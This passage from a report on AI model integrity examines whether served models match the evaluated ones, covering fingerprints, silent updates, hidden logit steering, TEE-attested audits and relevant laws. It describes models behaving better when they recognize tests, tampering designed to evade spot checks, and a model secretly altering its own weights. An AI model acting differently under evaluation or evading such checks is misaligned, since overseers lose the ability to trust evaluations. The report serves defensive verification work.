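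The evaluation itself also has to be sound. A model might behave better when it recognizes a test, even if the server runs exactly the system that evaluators examined. To look for this, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so during real use, but acknowledges that a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Checking the weights would not reveal this difference in behavior, because the weights are the same in both cases.

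### Whether outsiders can match the two models

Some providers publish information that might help outsiders identify the system behind a model name. OpenAI's API has returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which the company said identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026, using six model names and keeping the prompt, settings and account the same.

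Every name returned many fingerprints. The most stable, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37, and the most common of those appeared in only 18.8% of its answers. GPT-4.1 returned 223. An auditor therefore can't use the fingerprint to recognize the tested system. OpenAI didn't necessarily change the weights each time the fingerprint changed, because the fingerprint can also change with the hardware or serving software, and many of the configurations may have behaved almost identically. OpenAI has since marked the feature as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

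*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer their models online and looked for any public way to link a tested model to the one in service.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
| Identify the tested version by a fixed name that customers can request | 1 |
| Let outsiders confirm that an answer came from the tested version | 0 |

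OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers request versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic was the only developer to identify the tested version. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The highest score is a cautious estimate of what a model could do, but it doesn't describe the released version exactly.

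A provider can also change models without changing the name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Customers who want a fixed version can often request a dated one, but they still have to trust the provider to supply it.

The same model can behave differently on another company's service. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model it served. Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that hosts can offer a fixed version. However, the hash gives weaker assurance than independent verification because customers have to trust that Replicate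 is running the version it identifies.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores cover only what companies disclose, so a zero doesn't show that a company is serving a different model from the one it tested. The company may have good internal records that outsiders can't see. Six of the nine developers also have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it, which limits outsiders' freedom to investigate.

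### Why behaviour doesn't identify its cause

An outsider who notices a change in a model's answers still has to work out what caused it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that observing answers can't generally settle this, because software can adjust the scores a model gives to possible tokens before the server picks one. Let P(w) be the probability the model gives to token w, and let Q(w) be the probability someone wants it to have. The software can add

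log(Q(w) ÷ P(w))

to each token's score. After the scores become probabilities again, the result is exactly Q. This works for any Q that uses only tokens the model already considered possible.

Suppose a model recommends brand A 40% of the time and brand B 60% of the time. Adding 0.405 to the score for A and subtracting 0.405 from the score for B reverses those percentages. A different model that recommended A 60% of the time without adjustment would give the same answers. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the provider had altered the weights, retrained the model or adjusted its scores.

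The proof shows that a suitable adjustment always exists, but not that it would be easy to calculate. Imitating another model on every possible prompt could require running that model too. Favouring one brand or political view on a few topics would be much easier, and Camargo is concerned about this kind of hidden steering. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that any major provider does this.

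The argument also doesn't apply to an auditor who has the original weights and can recompute the answers, but customers of closed models usually can't do this.

Camargo therefore proposes that hardware sign a statement covering the whole system:

R = Sign(h(weights), h(runtime policy), h(sampler), h(code), t)

Here h is a hash function, the runtime policy is any rule that changes activations or scores, the sampler is the method for choosing tokens, and t is the time. Unless these are attested together, a provider could prove that it loaded the right weights while using other software to change the answers. The formula leaves out the system prompt and any documents the system retrieves. Camargo includes both in a longer list of things a provider could commit to, and the incidents with Grok's system prompt suggest that a practical version should cover them.

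A signed statement would show which policy ran, but someone would still have to judge whether that policy was fair or legal. As with other attestation, the server would also have to repeat the measurements before each new signature, or it would miss later changes.

### Repeating the tests in service

A provider can rerun its safety tests on the live model, which works well for common faults. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n random tests include at least one affected answer is

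1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that affects 1 request in 100, 1,000 tests will almost certainly include an affected answer. But if tampering shows on only 1 in 10,000, the chance is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

If a fault alters one answer in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered answer. At 1,000 tests a day, that would take a month. In the same month, a service that answers ten million requests a day would give about 30,000 altered answers.

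Testing through the public interface is even less effective when only some servers have the fault. Suppose one server in 200 holds altered weights, and those weights affect 1 in 10,000 of its answers. One request in two million would get an altered answer, and 1,000 tests would have about a 0.05% chance of including one. The provider can avoid the 200-fold drop in the rate of altered answers by testing each server separately, but outsiders usually can't choose which server answers them.

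These calculations assume that the tests resemble real requests. If only a secret phrase triggers the altered behaviour, even a million ordinary questions may never produce it. The tester also has to recognize a bad answer, which would be hard with an answer like Eclypsium's altered forecast of an invasion.

Finally, the system has to treat tests like any other request. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who knows an auditor's questions can adjust a new system until it answers them as the old one did. Asking more questions of the same kind won't solve this. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising tests as normal traffic by varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use. An intruder could similarly alter the system but leave its responses to the provider's regular test account unchanged, so the provider should disguise its own tests too.

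### Evaluations inside trusted hardware

If the same hash appears in both the test report and the server's attestation, users have much better evidence that the two models match. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that makes this link in three steps:

1. If the model needs to be smaller, a program inside a TEE compresses it and publishes a signed record of the hashes before and after.
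2. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score.
3. A TEE that serves users loads the model only if its hash matches the published record. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

Users can check that the model they reach has a particular audit result without seeing its weights or the tests. The auditor never sees the weights either, and the developer doesn't see the tests.

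Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table compares the prototype with the same 4-bit model outside the enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, processor with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
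| 4-bit, processor without TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 16-bit, GPU without TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the CPU without a TEE. With the TEE, the listed prices work out to about 48 times the GPU's. Most of the slowdown came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the TEE reduced speed by only about 10%. The TEE doubled the price mainly because it needed a larger machine.

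GPUs that support confidential computing avoid most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. TEEs now look able to run ordinary inference on models with more than 400 billion weights without a prohibitive slowdown, though *Position* (2026) argued in May that they couldn't yet do so. Asad and Grunseid measured only a small performance loss across eight Blackwell GPUs, which together have enough memory for a model of that size. Inspecting such a model's activations in detail could still be much slower.

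The optional compression step creates a more serious problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model and then serve the original, using the signed record to show that the audit is a reasonable approximation. But the record proves only that the compressed model was made from the original, and the quantization experiments show that two such models can behave differently.

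The design checks the weights only when it loads them, so a later bit flip could go unnoticed. Schnabl and colleagues limit this risk by giving each user session a fresh trusted execution environment (TEE), which would reload and recheck the model. But copying even their small model into the TEE could take up to two minutes, so a busy service would probably keep the same copy running for longer. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon.

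### A pilot with a commercial model

Google and several partners have since evaluated a commercial model in this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran inside a TEE with an H100 GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supplied encrypted prompts from a private part of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

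The pilot aimed to keep Google's weights secret from the evaluators and the evaluators' prompts secret from Google. A developer that sees the test questions might train a later model on them, even by accident, which would make the scores misleading. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article, and report that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

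The evaluators couldn't inspect all the software. The original plan let Google hide sensitive code only if that code used approved functions that couldn't send data out of the TEE. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this rule took too much work, so AVERI accepted that some proprietary code would run without inspection. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the TEE's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google supplied the model, operated the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation through its own service, so the evaluators had to take much more on trust than the general design requires.

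The pilot also didn't test whether Gemini's users get the same model. Google loaded a copy for the evaluation, and the procedure ends by shutting down the TEE. To connect the results to the public service, Google would have to publish the tested model's hash and have its ordinary servers attest to the same hash, as in the last step of *Attestable Audits*.

Trask and colleagues speculate that similar technology could stop a highly capable model from secretly altering its own weights, because the hash would no longer match and the system would halt. A program would have to keep rechecking the weights, since attestation at start-up would not detect a later change.

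Other proposals cover more of the system around the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that would hash a public agency's model, software, prompt template and scoring rules. An outside verifier would compare the hashes with a signed public list, so the agency couldn't quietly change its instructions after announcing them. *KNOX* (2026) is designed for agents and signs a record of each model call, decision and delegated task. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a checkpoint that examines a model's signatures and records before it enters service, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. Like other load-time checks, the checkpoint would miss later changes.

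### What laws and voluntary rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also comply by other means, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

The rules for the most capable models in the EU's code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, come closest to requiring that the model in service match the one evaluated. Before release, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions it will offer and includes the system prompt. It must update the report if a later change could materially undermine its case that the model is acceptably safe, and if that change is deliberate, it must finish a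 new risk assessment before releasing the change. The code also requires monitoring after release and access for independent evaluators to the most capable version on the market.

These duties depend on the developer knowing about the change, so an undetected bit flip or intruder gives it no reason to update its report. Quantization could require an update if it materially changed the model's behaviour, but the developer might not discover this without testing the quantized version. The code doesn't require developers to publish a hash of the tested model or prove that their servers are running that model.

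Its security rules focus on theft and unauthorized release or access. They call for confidential computing "as appropriate" to prevent access to unreleased weights during use. They also mention sabotage of a model's training and use, but the specific measure they list, checking training data for tampering, wouldn't reveal a change to a running model.

California's SB 53 addresses modification more directly. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they decide that a modification is substantial (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). This gives developers some freedom to set the threshold.

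The framework must also cover how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. "Unreleased" could mean any weights the public can't download, including those of a closed model in service, or only the weights of models the developer hasn't launched. Under the second reading, the requirement would stop applying to a model once it launched.

SB 53 treats unauthorized modification of weights as a critical safety incident, but Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the modification has to result in death or bodily injury. Tampering that altered a model's medical advice and caused a patient's death would meet that condition, but tampering that changed its answers about an election probably wouldn't, unless it also fell under another part of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

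New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same requirements for unreleased weights and substantially modified models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an unauthorized modification again counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both states' provisions on model changes rely on the developer to notice and disclose the changes, and don't give users a way to check for them.

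The EU code suggests that developers explain how their security compares with voluntary guidance such as RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. That report defines five security levels by how capable an attacker the developer can keep from stealing the weights. Strong protection against theft usually makes tampering harder, but reaching a high level still wouldn't show that the served weights match the tested ones.

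*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework in which the developer promises to test the model again after adding safeguards. This is useful because the safeguards are part of the system people will use. The framework scored 0% in the review for outside verification of its deployment measures because it mentioned none.

### How much priority tampering deserves

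There is a reasonable case that developers should worry about other threats first. An intruder who can rewrite weights in memory can often also steal them, read users' conversations or change answers before users see them. These attacks take less skill than finding an edit that changes one answer and leaves the rest alone. An employee may need only a text editor to change a model's behavior, as the changes to Grok's system prompt showed. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering a model's weights in service. Abraham and Bucknall add that many changes after release affect prompts, filters and the routing of requests, while current rules focus mainly on the model itself. On this view, a company should require review of system prompt edits before it spends heavily on protecting weights.

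The argument for taking weight tampering seriously is that it could be hard to notice, last a long time and reach many people. An altered weight is harder to find than a change to the system prompt, which engineers can read and users can sometimes extract, because it is one number among billions. Its effect would also continue even if the company rewrote the prompt. A small bias in a popular model could influence millions of people without producing an answer that any of them would report.

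However, an attacker would have trouble getting all these advantages at once. Editing the weights in one server's memory avoids a check of the stored file, but the change affects only that server's users and disappears when the server reloads the model. Altering the stored file could reach every server and survive restarts, but a signature check would catch the change during loading unless the attacker had also defeated that check.

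A provider can therefore make the most damaging kind of tampering much harder with a fairly cheap measure. Reviewing and recording changes to the system prompt is also cheap, so it can do both. It is harder to decide whether to pay for repeated memory checks, confidential computing or proofs of individual answers. Those make most sense when the model's users are people a government might want to influence, such as officials or military planners.

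The two sets of risks also overlap. An employee who can approve a new system prompt may also be able to approve a new model file. The EU code's definition of insider threats includes AI systems as well as people. Requiring a second person to approve either kind of change would protect against a dishonest employee or a compromised account.
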